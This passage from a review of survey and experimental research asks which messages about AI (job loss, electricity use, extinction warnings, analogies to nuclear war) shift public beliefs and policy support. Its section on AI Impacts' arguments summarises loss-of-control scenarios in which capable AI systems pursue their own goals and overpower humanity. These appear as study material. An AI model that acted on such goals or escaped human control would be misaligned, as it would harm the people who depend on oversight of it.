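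A MaxDiff score is even weaker evidence that people will act than their stated willingness to act. Trippenbach and colleagues call their ranking an "experimental validation", but it had no control group, and they call for controlled studies that measure attitudes and behavior. Extinction warnings have already changed people's beliefs in Hoes and Gilardi's controlled experiments.

### What people worry about

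A second study from October 2025 also put superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, near the bottom. *What concerns people about AI?*, a report by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, asked 403 Americans to rate their concern about 16 possible problems from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"). The table ranks the problems by average rating.

| Rank | Concern | Rank | Concern |
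|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misinformation | 9 | Plagiarism of human work |
| 2 | Scams and manipulation | 10 | Bias and discrimination |
| 3 | Authoritarian control | 11 | Inequality |
| 4 | Job loss | 12 | Secret use of AI |
| 5 | Concentration of power | 13 | Superintelligence |
| 6 | Autonomous weapons | 14 | Low-quality content |
| 7 | Giving up control to AI | 15 | Relationships with AI |
| 8 | Ideological bias | 16 | Suffering of AI systems |

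This study used different respondents and a different method from the Seismic Foundation's test, so the matching results on superintelligence are some evidence that the finding is real. Americans seem to have found superintelligence less pressing than job loss in late 2025.

Other parts of the ranking depend heavily on who asks and how. Relationships with AI came 15th in Clearer Thinking's ranking, but in the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey, 60% of people were concerned about AI's effect on relationships, slightly more than the 57% concerned about jobs. Clearer Thinking had no separate item on children. The Seismic Foundation's ranking covered six themes and left out misinformation, which came first in Clearer Thinking's, so it did not compare misinformation with jobs.

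The ranking also shows that some risks don't fit neatly into either present harms or extinction. Authoritarian control came third and autonomous weapons sixth. AI is already used for both to some degree, but few Americans encounter either in daily life. Either could be disastrous, so campaigners can leave out extinction and still warn about large harms. Both also involve people using AI against other people, which fits the Quinnipiac poll in which more respondents worried about humans misusing AI than about AI agents acting on their own.

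The differences between concerns were modest, too. Every concern, including superintelligence, averaged above 2 ("somewhat concerned"), except the suffering of AI systems. Participants who were more concerned about one problem also tended to be more concerned about the others. The average correlation between two concerns was 0.48, where 0 means no connection and 1 means a perfect one. MaxDiff can't show this pattern because it makes participants choose between concerns.

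Travis M. also randomly assigned people in the survey to see either a one-sentence definition of each problem or the definition plus a longer description with examples. The longer text on superintelligence, for example, described a scenario in which a billion AIs work together, each smarter than any human, and included a warning that losing control of them could end all life on Earth. Across the 16 problems, the 203 people who saw the longer texts were on average 0.14 points more concerned than the 200 who saw only definitions. The difference was not statistically significant, and Travis M. concludes that more detail does not meaningfully raise concern.

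The study was too small to justify that conclusion. Judging by how widely the answers varied, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to +0.32 points. The top of that range is 8% of the scale, about as large as the 7% shift that Hoes and Gilardi found in their first study, so the experiment can't rule out either an effect of that size or no effect. It also tested only the extra detail, since both groups read a definition of every danger. Because the result averages all 16 problems, it doesn't show whether vivid examples help a message about scams more than one about superintelligence.

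A finding from Travis M.'s survey may also help explain why participants in the Seismic Foundation's focus groups said nothing about politics. In the survey, 43% of people were more concerned about AI's effects on society than about its effects on their own lives, and only 2.4% were more concerned about themselves. The most personal threat may not be the most powerful one for a campaign, because people may regard a threat to their own job as something to handle themselves and a threat to everyone's jobs as something for the government.

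### Populist videos about jobs

Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that tests messages for Democrats, found a similar gap. In its March 2026 survey, 56% of Americans were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job to AI within a year, while 79% were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from such losses. The figures come from its slide deck *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, which advises politicians to talk about AI as part of an economy rigged against ordinary people.

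The deck's evidence that this approach persuades anyone is on its last results slide, which summarizes survey experiments run between January 2025 and March 2026 on more than 1,000 videos in the style of social media posts. For each video, the firm estimated how much watching it raised support for Democrats. Videos with a populist message about AI did better than videos on other topics. This result is more useful to a campaign than a MaxDiff ranking, which doesn't measure changes in political support.

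The slide's one example script opens by claiming that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, without saying who made that forecast. It accuses large corporations of planning to fire everyone and keep the profits. It then offers an "American Stability Plan" that would guarantee a new job to anyone who loses theirs to AI, protect their income up to $250,000, provide health care without premiums, and protect them from losing their home. Corporations and billionaires would pay for the plan.

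Viewers see the warning, the villain and the promises together, so the experiment can't show which of them worked. The promise of free health care, for example, might win votes for Democrats even in a video that never mentions AI. Higher support for Democrats also doesn't show that viewers worried more about AI or wanted stricter rules for it. To test whether warnings about jobs work better than warnings about extinction, a researcher would have to pair both with equally clear villains and equally generous promises.

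Randomly assigning viewers to a video also doesn't ensure that every topic gets an equally good script and presenter, which weakens the comparison between topics. Timing may matter too. According to Blue Rose Research, AI gained more in importance over the previous year than any other issue, although it ranked only 29th of 39. If most of the AI videos came late in the period, they may have benefited from news that earlier videos on other topics did not have. The slide's text doesn't give the size of the advantage, so readers can't judge whether it would matter in an election.

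The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that favors rapid adoption of new technology, replied angrily in *Polling as Propaganda*, calling the deck a Democratic messaging document. Most of its objections concern the poll questions, not the videos.

ITIF's best point is about loaded choices. Blue Rose Research asked people to choose between two priorities for the government. One was helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limits tech companies' profits. The other was giving those companies incentives to innovate, even if they profit while eliminating American jobs. People chose help for workers by 58% to 20%. ITIF is right that this is little evidence of what people want, because someone who favors both innovation and help for workers has no good answer. But the objection doesn't apply to the experiments, which measured support for Democrats.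 Even a badly worded question can reveal a video's effect if viewers and non-viewers are asked the same question.

ITIF also makes a weaker objection, that the firm primed respondents with talk of a rigged economy before asking about AI. But the question about a rigged economy came from a December 2025 survey, and the questions about AI and jobs came from surveys three months later. Priming is still possible, since the deck does not give the order of the questions, but ITIF offers no evidence of it.

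ITIF also complains that the deck leads with the 69% who thought AI smarter than humans would be mostly harmful, and buries a balanced result, in which 44% were optimistic about AI's future and 41% pessimistic. Both results are on the same slide, under a title that begins "Americans aren't wholly anti-AI". ITIF leaves out a third result on that slide, that only 18% were optimistic about AI's long-term impact on society and 39% were pessimistic. The two questions about optimism are similar but got very different answers, which is a good reason not to base an argument on either.

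ITIF says that mainstream economic research supports nothing close to the 75% figure and accuses the firm of "optimizing disinformation". A false claim does not invalidate the experiment, because the video may still have changed people's minds, but it limits what an honest campaign can learn from the result. A video with a defensible forecast might persuade fewer people, and in a real campaign opponents would attack the number, which nobody does in a survey. The script is one example out of more than 1,000 videos, so the advantage of AI populism need not depend on it. Blue Rose Research printed only that script, so it is unclear how much the advantage depends on similar claims.

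ITIF's first complaint was about the firm's partisan purpose. As with any sponsored test, that purpose is a reason for caution, but it does not make the finding wrong.

### A present harm with a control group

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested a present harm with a stronger design. In a preregistered experiment, they recruited Americans through Prolific and kept 2,142 after removing people who rushed or failed an attention check. They randomly assigned each person to a control group that read nothing or to one of four short texts, two negative and two positive. Within each pair, one text credited its information to a scientist and the other to a news article. The source hardly mattered, so the results below combine the two versions.

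The negative text said that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity in a year as Ireland does, and that AI servers might one day need as much as the Netherlands or Sweden. The positive text said that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, or by 40% if combined with energy efficiency policies and low-carbon power.

The table shows how far each text moved people from the control group. All the answers are on scales from −100 to +100.

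| Outcome | Positive text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|
| AI is good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI is good for humanity | +1.8 (not significant) | −10.5 |
| AI companies should face stricter environmental rules | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| Government should subsidize AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Preference for an AI-enabled thermostat | +11.2 | +2.3 (not significant) |
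| Expected future use of chatbots | −0.6 (not significant) | −9.3 |
| Likelihood of buying a chatbot subscription | +8.0 | −4.1 (not significant) |

The negative text lowered readers' opinion of AI's effect on the environment and on humanity, and they expected to use chatbots less. Their views of AI's effect on their own lives and work also fell by nearly 6 points each. The effects on views about life and work, and the drop in support for subsidies, disappeared when Brodeur and colleagues left out statistical controls for things such as age and earlier use of AI.

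Support for stricter environmental rules rose by 5.4 points. This is the result that matters most to campaigners, but the evidence for it is not very strong. Its p-value was 0.027 in a one-sided test, which counts only changes in the predicted direction. The one-sided test is legitimate because Brodeur and colleagues registered the prediction beforehand, but a two-sided test would give about 0.054, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

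The positive text improved opinions of AI's environmental impact and raised support for subsidies by 15 points. It also made people more interested in AI-enabled thermostats, fridges and washing machines. It did not improve their view of what AI will do for humanity, and its effect on support for regulation was inconclusive.

Much of this pattern probably depends on how closely the text matched the question. The positive text and the subsidy were both about energy use in buildings. The negative text was about AI in general and mentioned ChatGPT, and it changed how much people expected to use chatbots but not which thermostat they preferred. Brodeur and colleagues suggest this explanation for some of the differences. For campaigners, this means that a message about one harm, such as electricity use, may raise support for a law against that harm but do little for a law about something else,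 such as safety testing.

The experiment had no extinction message, so any comparison with extinction is indirect. The negative text shifted beliefs about the environment by 29.4 points on a 200-point scale, or 15%. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines shifted belief in AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 6% to 7%. This does not show that environmental harm is twice as persuasive, because the control group's average answer on the environment was 8.5, close to neutral, and people without a settled view are easier to move. Participants could also tell from the texts what the study was about, so demand effects may have enlarged the shift.

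The comparison within the experiment is more reliable. Even though the text described a concrete, current harm, it moved support for stricter AI rules by less than 3% of the scale, while moving beliefs about AI's effect on the environment by 15%. The control group's average support was about 42 out of 100, so a lack of room to rise does not explain the difference.

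## Do forecasts of job loss and early arrival change what people want from government?

Experiments on job loss have found a gap between beliefs and policy support much like the one Brodeur and colleagues found for electricity use. Forecasts that AI will take jobs make people somewhat more worried, but they have rarely raised support for particular policies, such as retraining. Saying that the losses are coming soon doesn't seem to increase that support.

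### Forecasts for 2026, 2030 and 2060

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested the effect of predicted AI arrival dates on 2,440 American adults in March 2024. They randomly assigned people to read one of three texts or to join a control group that got no date. In each text, experts predicted that AI could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. This "transformative AI" was predicted to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the text.

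Respondents then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, and rated their worry about job loss. They also gave their views on policies including retraining, limits on automation and universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone).

Moving the forecast date earlier generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for any of these three policies, according to the article's abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Together, the three forecasts did raise concern about unemployment caused by technology, but did not change policy preferences. Readers also expected automation somewhat sooner, though UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) treats that change as too small to matter.

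Accounts of the study disagree about which forecast date worried people. The university's article says that earlier dates made respondents slightly more anxious, but also that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* says the 2060 forecast caused more worry than the 2026 one.

The abstract contradicts the claim that earlier dates made people more anxious. It is consistent with 2060 being the only date with a significant effect, but that would not show that 2060 worried people more than 2026 did. If the four groups were the same size, each had about 610 people, and a difference from the control group had to be roughly 6 percentage points to be significant. Two dates could then have almost identical effects, with a 6-point rise counted as significant and a 5-point rise not.

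The study was large enough to detect a large increase in support for retraining or basic income, but it could easily have missed an increase of 3 points.

### Were the near dates hard to believe?

Menon and Zhang suggested that the 2060 forecast may have seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. They did not test this, and UC Merced lists the credibility of expert forecasts among the things the study left out. They could have tested it by asking respondents how believable each forecast was.

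Other evidence only partly supports the explanation. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a non-profit research group, the median American expected human-level AI within five years, according to *Public opinion on AI safety*. Someone who expected it by 2028 had no obvious reason to doubt experts who said 2030, yet the 2030 forecast did not significantly raise worry either. The 2026 forecast was earlier than most people's own guess, so people are more likely to have doubted it. People may also expect human-level AI soon but doubt that their employer will replace them quickly.

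According to ScienceBlog, the question about worry concerned job loss within the next decade, so a believable forecast for 2060 should have made people feel safer. Credibility might explain why the 2026 forecast had little effect, but it can't easily explain why the 2060 forecast had one. Chance is a simpler explanation, given three forecasts and several outcomes. Any text about AI replacing nurses and software engineers might also be a little worrying, whatever its date.

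### Information about automation

Zhang found much the same before ChatGPT existed. In three experiments reported in *No rage against machines* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019), making people more aware of automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports in its review of past research that people's factual beliefs about automation did change, whether the information was general or about their own job.

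Some experiments changed policy views, but the views that changed differed between studies. Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2021), in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, distinguished between compensating workers and protecting them by slowing technological change. In their Spanish experiment, information about technological risk raised support only for slowing technological change. In the United States, Menon and Zhang found no rise in support for limits on automation.

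Golin and Rauh (2022), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, found the opposite pattern to the Spanish study. They asked 4,284 American workers how likely they were to lose their job to automation within ten years, and the average answer was 35%. They then told a randomly chosen half the average risk for their occupation. Workers who learned that their risk was 50 to 100 percentage points higher than they had thought wanted income taxes 4 percentage points higher and favored a basic income more than twice as large. Learning that their risk was higher than expected also raised workers' support for government-funded retraining, but did not make them more willing to retrain.

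This is the best evidence that news about job loss can change what people want from government, but the large effects apply to people who received a figure more than 50 points above their own guess. There must have been few of them, because even workers in food preparation and transport put their own risk at just under 50% on average. The figures were only averages of workers' guesses from May 2020, although Golin and Rauh told some participants that they came from a study by expert economists at Oxford.

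### A politician's warning in three countries

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. A control group read nothing, and everyone else read one of three statements by a fictitious politician. In the pessimistic statement, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic one, the politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote AI. The balanced statement combined the two. Participants who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue.

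The table shows the change from the control group in percentage points.

| Outcome | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says politicians should intervene on automation and AI | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses when giving reasons | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign one of three petitions | −3.0 | −3.5 | not significant |

The warning about jobs raised demand for government action from 64%. It included a promise as well as a forecast, so the combination may have caused the rise. The promise alone is unlikely to explain it, because the optimistic statement also promised new policies but reduced demand for intervention.

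By contrast, support for specific policies on regulation, redistribution and education rose slightly among people who read any of the statements, even the optimistic one, and by similar amounts whichever statement they read. Reading about the subject at all seems to have had this effect, so it can't be attributed to the forecast of job losses. Battiston and colleagues say in their discussion that the statements did not increase demand for redistribution or for regulating big technology companies, which is too strong given their results.

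The study's main finding, that "politicizing AI" reduces mobilization, holds only for the optimistic and balanced statements, which made people less willing to sign a petition. The pessimistic statement had no significant effect, so the study provides no evidence that a campaign warning about jobs would gain or lose signers. About 43% of respondents said they would sign, but only about 3% did so on the petition website, and the researchers could not link those signatures to the statements people had read.

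### Giving people AI to use

People might take the threat more seriously after seeing what AI can do than after reading an abstract forecast. Haslberger and colleagues tested this in July 2023 with 1,041 British adults who had ChatGPT accounts. Everyone improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged two opposing arguments and answered questions about a difficult text. The researchers randomly assigned 504 people to use ChatGPT and the other 537 to work without it.

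People who used ChatGPT were no more afraid of losing their job. They were 5 to 8 points more likely to see AI as beneficial, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it. They still became more supportive of government-provided training. There was weaker evidence that support for unemployment benefits and guaranteed jobs also rose. Haslberger and colleagues think users expected to gain from AI themselves but worried about other people. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it directly, and the rise in support for training came entirely from men.

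The lack of fear may not have lasted as AI improved and people used it more. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues found that workers who use AI for more hours a week are more afraid of losing their jobs, especially those who use it for core tasks such as programming. This is a correlation, and programmers may have other reasons to worry. But how people felt after a few tasks with the 2023 version of ChatGPT is also a poor guide to how they feel after using AI all day at work.

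Showing people AI doing their own work might have more effect. Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of AI doing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

### Why job messages rank first but change so little

Messages about jobs came first in the ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues, yet information about job loss has changed policy preferences surprisingly little. This discrepancy arises partly because people tend to pick messages they already agree with.

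In the control group of Battiston and colleagues' experiment, 66% already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The pessimistic statement increased mentions of job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic beforehand. Golin and Rauh's effects likewise came mainly from workers who learned that their risk was higher than they had thought. In an experiment in the United States and Germany, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found that scientific information about automation reduced concern. It also had opposite effects on policy demand depending on people's prior beliefs, and such effects can cancel out to an average near zero.

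High concern can't be the whole explanation, because worried people could still have become more supportive of a policy. They may also disagree about which policy they want. *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (August 2026), by CSAIP, a group that develops economic policies for AI, reported growing anxiety about economic displacement but no consensus on what to do. Suppose a forecast makes 6 in 100 readers want the government to do something new. If they divide equally between retraining, basic income and limits on automation, support for each rises by only 2 points, which Menon and Zhang's study would probably have missed. This split would also explain why Battiston and colleagues found a clear rise in the general demand for intervention. At least in the published example, the job videos that Blue Rose Research tested avoided this problem by offering viewers a specific plan.

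Some remedies may also fail to address what people fear. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026), a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in four countries, found that a fifth of workers would keep their job even if offered a guaranteed income of up to 120% of their salary. A forecast of mass unemployment gives such people little reason to want a basic income. Others may not trust the government to help. Labroots (2026) reports that in a British experiment with 1,202 people, telling respondents that AI will replace jobs lowered their trust in political institutions.

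People's policy views can still depend on what AI does to jobs. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports a survey in 11 countries from spring 2024, around the time of Menon and Zhang's experiment. Demand for strict rules on workplace AI fell sharply in scenarios where AI also created new jobs. Respondents are asked to take the job losses in a scenario as given, but a forecast can change their views only if they believe it.

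Information about job loss can also strongly affect decisions that people control themselves. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, an experiment with 2,000 American and British managers, a video about AI displacing workers reduced the managers' intention to adopt AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. This may be partly because of efficacy, the belief that one's own action would help.

### From 2024 to late 2026

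The 2024 results on dates are a weak guide to how people would respond now, because they come from one study and 2026 is no longer in the future. The share of Americans under 30 who expect AI to reduce jobs has also risen, from 63% in 2024 to 73%, and the figure for all adults is now 71%, according to Pew Research Center data in TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life*. In an October 2026 survey of over 7,300 adults, people expected AI to speed up economic growth but not to create jobs (Berkowitz, 2026, *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*).

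As with extinction warnings, this could make a new forecast either more or less effective. Proposed remedies are also becoming less vague. Garekar (2026) reported in *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* that by June 2026 AI was displacing workers on a visible scale and policymakers in Washington were considering ideas such as government stakes in AI companies. A warning tied to a proposal that people have heard of might have more effect than the bare forecasts of 2024.

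The weak effect on specific policies is more likely to hold, since it appeared both before and after ChatGPT and in several countries. Researchers at Cornell University have registered a new experiment, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, which received ethics approval in June 2026. They plan to recruit 1,500 people, with 250 in each main group. The margin of error for a difference between two groups that size would be almost 9 percentage points, so the experiment could detect a large change since 2024 but would probably miss a small one.

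## Which arguments, comparisons and images make AI risk seem plausible?

A warning of AI catastrophe, like any forecast, is unlikely to change what people want if they don't believe it, so it has to give some idea of how AI could do so much harm. The earlier experiments on extinction used headlines, articles and videos that mixed several explanations, so the results don't show which ones people found plausible. Katja Grace and Nathan Young, who compiled arguments about AI risk for the research group AI Impacts, tested the arguments one at a time.

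### Ten arguments and a decoy

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (Grace and Young, AI Impacts, 2024) surveyed about 570 Americans over four rounds, 500 of them in the main round. Participants first estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose much of its power. They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

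Ten of the arguments were real, each a short list of premises. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives them in full. The eleventh was a decoy. Grace and Young introduced it, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but its conclusion was only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. The table groups the arguments by how much they raised people's estimates.

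| Rise in estimates | Argument | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | Human non-alignment | AI could give some people the power to create a future that most others would consider catastrophic |
| Largest | Catastrophic tools | AI will speed up the development of other dangerous technologies and give more people access to them |
| Largest | Speed | Events will move too fast for people to make real choices |
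| Middle | Second species | Humans dominate other animals because of their superior abilities, and AI will dominate humans in the same way |
| Middle | Competent non-aligned agents | Highly capable AI systems will pursue goals that conflict with human welfare |
| Middle | Inferiority | People will leave most decisions to AI because it makes them better, and will lose control |
| Smallest | Multi-agent dynamics | AI will intensify competition that can leave everyone worse off |
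| Smallest | Black boxes | Nobody understands how AI systems work inside, so powerful ones may do enormous unintended harm |
| Smallest | Large impacts | AI will have very large effects, and large effects bring large risks |
| Smallest | Music (decoy) | AI might contribute a lot to music production |
| Smallest | Expert opinion | Many of the people best placed to judge the risk take it seriously |

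None of the arguments changed estimates of AI risk much. In the main round, 65% of participants gave the same estimate both times, 20% gave a higher one and 15% a lower one. The real arguments raised estimates by about 1.3 percentage points on average, compared with 6.8 points in the Existential Risk Observatory's first study. About 100 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered them. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 6% of the time, so the test doesn't quite establish that the arguments raised estimates at all.

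The decoy, a claim about AI and music, was among the three worst of the eleven arguments at raising estimates, but participants rated it the third most compelling. They may have been rating whether it was true, which it probably is, rather than whether it gave them a reason to fear AI. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. Answers like these are a reason to distrust any test that asks people how convincing a message is, including MaxDiff rankings.

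The answer format affected the numbers too. Some participants typed a figure, others moved a slider, and others clicked a button for a range, such as 5–25%. Slider users changed their answers more often in both directions, perhaps because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. Button users gave much lower estimates before they had read anything. Young suspected that the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. Estimates from surveys with different answer formats are therefore hard to compare.

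### Adding counterarguments

In the first round, Grace and Young printed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. Many who lowered it said they found the argument fairly compelling. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose slightly overall.

A split of 21 to 7 is unlikely to be due to chance. But Grace and Young compared separate rounds instead of randomly assigning participants to see the counterarguments, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The counterarguments also came last, with no replies. For example, the second-species argument was followed by the point that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously dominated them. A reader who commented on the results suggested printing a reply after each counterargument.

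The Harvard event that Kestin and Soares studied somewhat supports that idea. Soares was there to answer Kestin's counterarguments, and far more people raised their estimate than lowered it. But the audience was unusually receptive, so this is weak evidence. The AI Impacts result still suggests that tests with no opposing view may overstate how well a warning works in a public debate.

### Human failures and alien agents

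Grace and Young noticed that the three most effective arguments were about normal human processes getting out of hand, while the next three were about AI as a dangerous new agent. One plausible explanation is that the arguments about human processes require the audience to accept fewer new claims. People already know that some humans abuse power, so to accept the human non-alignment argument, they only need to believe that AI will make those humans more powerful. To accept the argument about competent agents, they must believe that AI systems will pursue goals of their own, that developers will fail to make those goals safe, and that the systems will be able to overpower humanity.

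Other surveys had similar results. Quinnipiac's respondents worried more about people misusing AI than about AI agents acting on their own, and in Travis M.'s survey, authoritarian control ranked well above superintelligence.

Many people also seem to think that a machine would need a mind to take over. For *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the FrameWorks Institute, a non-profit that advises advocacy groups on communication, ran focus groups and interviews in which it told participants that AI finds patterns in data but is not conscious as humans are. People who had argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over seemed reassured. The institute welcomes this because it wants the public to pay more attention to bias and injustice, but a single sentence like this may be enough to undo campaigners' argument about loss of control. Warnings could explain that the argument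 about competent agents doesn't depend on consciousness, only on systems that pursue goals and are good at achieving them.

Describing AI in human terms does not seem to make the danger more believable. In their main experiment, Hou and colleagues had some people read about how AI systems "think" and make decisions, and others read about the "mechanisms" behind them. They made similar changes to texts about recommendation systems. Among the 718 people who read one of these texts, the results favored no difference between the two wordings on 12 of 13 outcomes, including whether humans might lose control of AI, and were inconclusive on the other.

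Another possibility is that participants were more familiar with the arguments about agents. They gave their first estimate before reading anything, and anyone who already knew the idea of machines turning against their makers had presumably taken it into account. A less familiar argument could then raise that person's estimate more, even if they found it no more convincing.

The pattern also has an exception. Competition between companies or countries is a human failure too, and AI Impacts' version of that argument even mentions nuclear weapons in the twentieth century. Yet it was among the least effective arguments, perhaps because the wording was too abstract.

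Chance may explain much of the ranking. With 500 people and eleven arguments, each argument had about 45 readers. If all the arguments were equally good, an average of about nine readers per argument would raise their estimate, but chance alone would make the number for each argument vary from about 4 to 14. Grace and Young also grouped the arguments after seeing the results, and they call the poll "small and scrappy". The other surveys had similar results, so the idea that human failures are easier to believe in is worth testing in a proper experiment. But the poll is not a good enough reason for a campaign to stop talking about AI agents.

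### The comparison with nuclear war and pandemics

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) tried another way of making extinction seem plausible in its 2023 statement, which placed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, two dangers that people already take seriously. In a survey that year by the research organization Rethink Priorities, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The organization then asked 1,101 other Americans, recruited through Prolific, whether they agreed and why. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the comments of the 342 who disagreed by theme, with some comments falling under several themes.

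| Reason for disagreeing | Share of objectors |
|---|---|
| Other priorities are more important | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable enough, for example because it has no feelings | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |

Many people in the first group objected to the comparison itself. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad", and others called the comparison extreme or unfair. These comments make it quite likely that the comparison reduced support for the statement.

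They don't prove it, however. The statement is about priorities, so anyone who rejects it is likely to talk about priorities, whatever comparison it contains. Many objectors named climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. They may have thought that AI should not be a global priority at all, in which case they would also have rejected a version without nuclear war and pandemics. People are also not very good at explaining their own opinions, as Rethink Priorities points out, and objectors may have settled on a reason after deciding that they disagreed.

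The comparison may have persuaded some of the 59% who agreed, by showing them how serious the danger was meant to be, but Rethink Priorities did not analyze their comments. An objector who thinks AI is less dangerous than nuclear war may still consider it dangerous and support strict rules. The objectors who named other priorities made up about 11% of the sample, and their answers do not show that the statement backfired.

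An experiment could settle much of this by randomly showing some people the statement without its last clause. It would also have to measure worry and support for particular laws, because people might agree more readily with the shorter statement but find it less alarming. Rethink Priorities recommended testing messages with and without such comparisons.

Objectors below the median age of 30 were more likely than older ones to name other priorities (43.3% versus 27.8%). If comparisons with other causes do put people off, young people may be the most affected, but Rethink Priorities had not predicted this difference and wants a larger study to confirm it. The third reason in the table is probably the most dated. One objector argued in 2023 that AI must be far from dangerous because Siri could not reliably take down a text message. People who have since watched AI agents do a day's work are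 less likely to find that convincing.

### Analogies

Campaigners also use comparisons to suggest what governments should do. Boscarino (2016), in *Chernobyl. Fukushima. Indian Point?*, describes analogy as inferring that two things that share one feature also share another. Comparing AI with nuclear weapons suggests that countries should control it by treaty. Comparing it with new drugs suggests that companies should have to prove a system safe before selling it, and comparing it with a new species suggests that humans could lose their dominant position. But audiences may carry over the wrong feature. For example, nuclear weapons don't launch themselves, so a listener might conclude that AI is dangerous only in the wrong hands.

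None of the experiments described so far tested the same warning with and without an analogy to nuclear weapons, drug approval or a new species. The "Doomsday" packet that Hou and colleagues used included a passage comparing the power of AI with that of nuclear weapons, but people read it along with several pages of other alarming material. AI Impacts' second-species argument, which is itself an analogy, did moderately well against the other arguments, but only about 45 people read it.

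The FrameWorks Institute has tested metaphors for AI in randomized experiments, but to explain bias rather than catastrophe. It ran three online survey experiments with 7,867 American adults, each with a control group that read nothing. A message describing AI as an echo of society's biases raised the belief that biased generative AI causes harm by less than 2%, which was not significant. A second version, in which AI also echoes the interests of powerful people, raised the belief by 6.5%. Because this version added a claim about power, that claim may explain the larger effect, rather than the metaphor.

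The institute published the echo metaphor's effect only on that belief, although it also asked about support for regulation and whether society could reduce bias in AI. Its third experiment tested 14 messages, enough that several statistically significant results could appear by chance. The metaphor may well help people understand bias, but no published evidence shows that it changes which laws they want.

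The nearest evidence on threatening comparisons concerns nuclear power. Boscarino used data from Marist Poll surveys of 2,544 American adults in August and December 2015. A control group answered questions about nuclear power without any introduction. The other groups first heard about the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, and two of them also heard it compared with an earlier accident, either Chernobyl or Three Mile Island.

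Overall, the reminders did not make people more likely to call nuclear power unsafe or to oppose it. Among Republicans, they seemed to have the opposite effect. Of the Republicans who heard about an accident, 75.1% considered nuclear power safe and 49.1% strongly supported it, compared with 64.5% and 34.7% in the control group. The views of Democrats and independents did not change significantly.

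Boscarino suggests that Republicans defended their existing support for nuclear power when they heard a case against it. But everyone who heard about an accident also heard that others consider nuclear power a reliable, domestic source of energy. Republicans may have liked that argument, so the result doesn't show that the reminders backfired. Boscarino also compared a disaster with earlier disasters involving the same technology, one Americans had held firm views about for decades. Comparing AI with nuclear weapons links two different technologies, and people may have less of a position to defend.

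Other studies in Boscarino's review found that analogies can change opinions. In one, comparing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere to water filling a bathtub increased support for immediate action on climate change. The bathtub analogy explains a process that many people misunderstand, while the accident reminders mostly repeated what people already knew. An analogy that explains how humans could lose control of AI may therefore be more useful than one that only conveys how bad the result would be, but these studies don't show whether it is.

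### Broad frames and film images

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested two of the most common frames for new technology, each in a single sentence, along with pictures. The experiment was part of a nationally representative survey of 1,936 American adults in March 2020, funded by the Charles Koch Foundation. Some people read that AI can make people safer and solve many of the world's problems (the "social progress" frame). Others read that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity" (the "Pandora's box" frame). A third group read both sentences, and a control group read neither.

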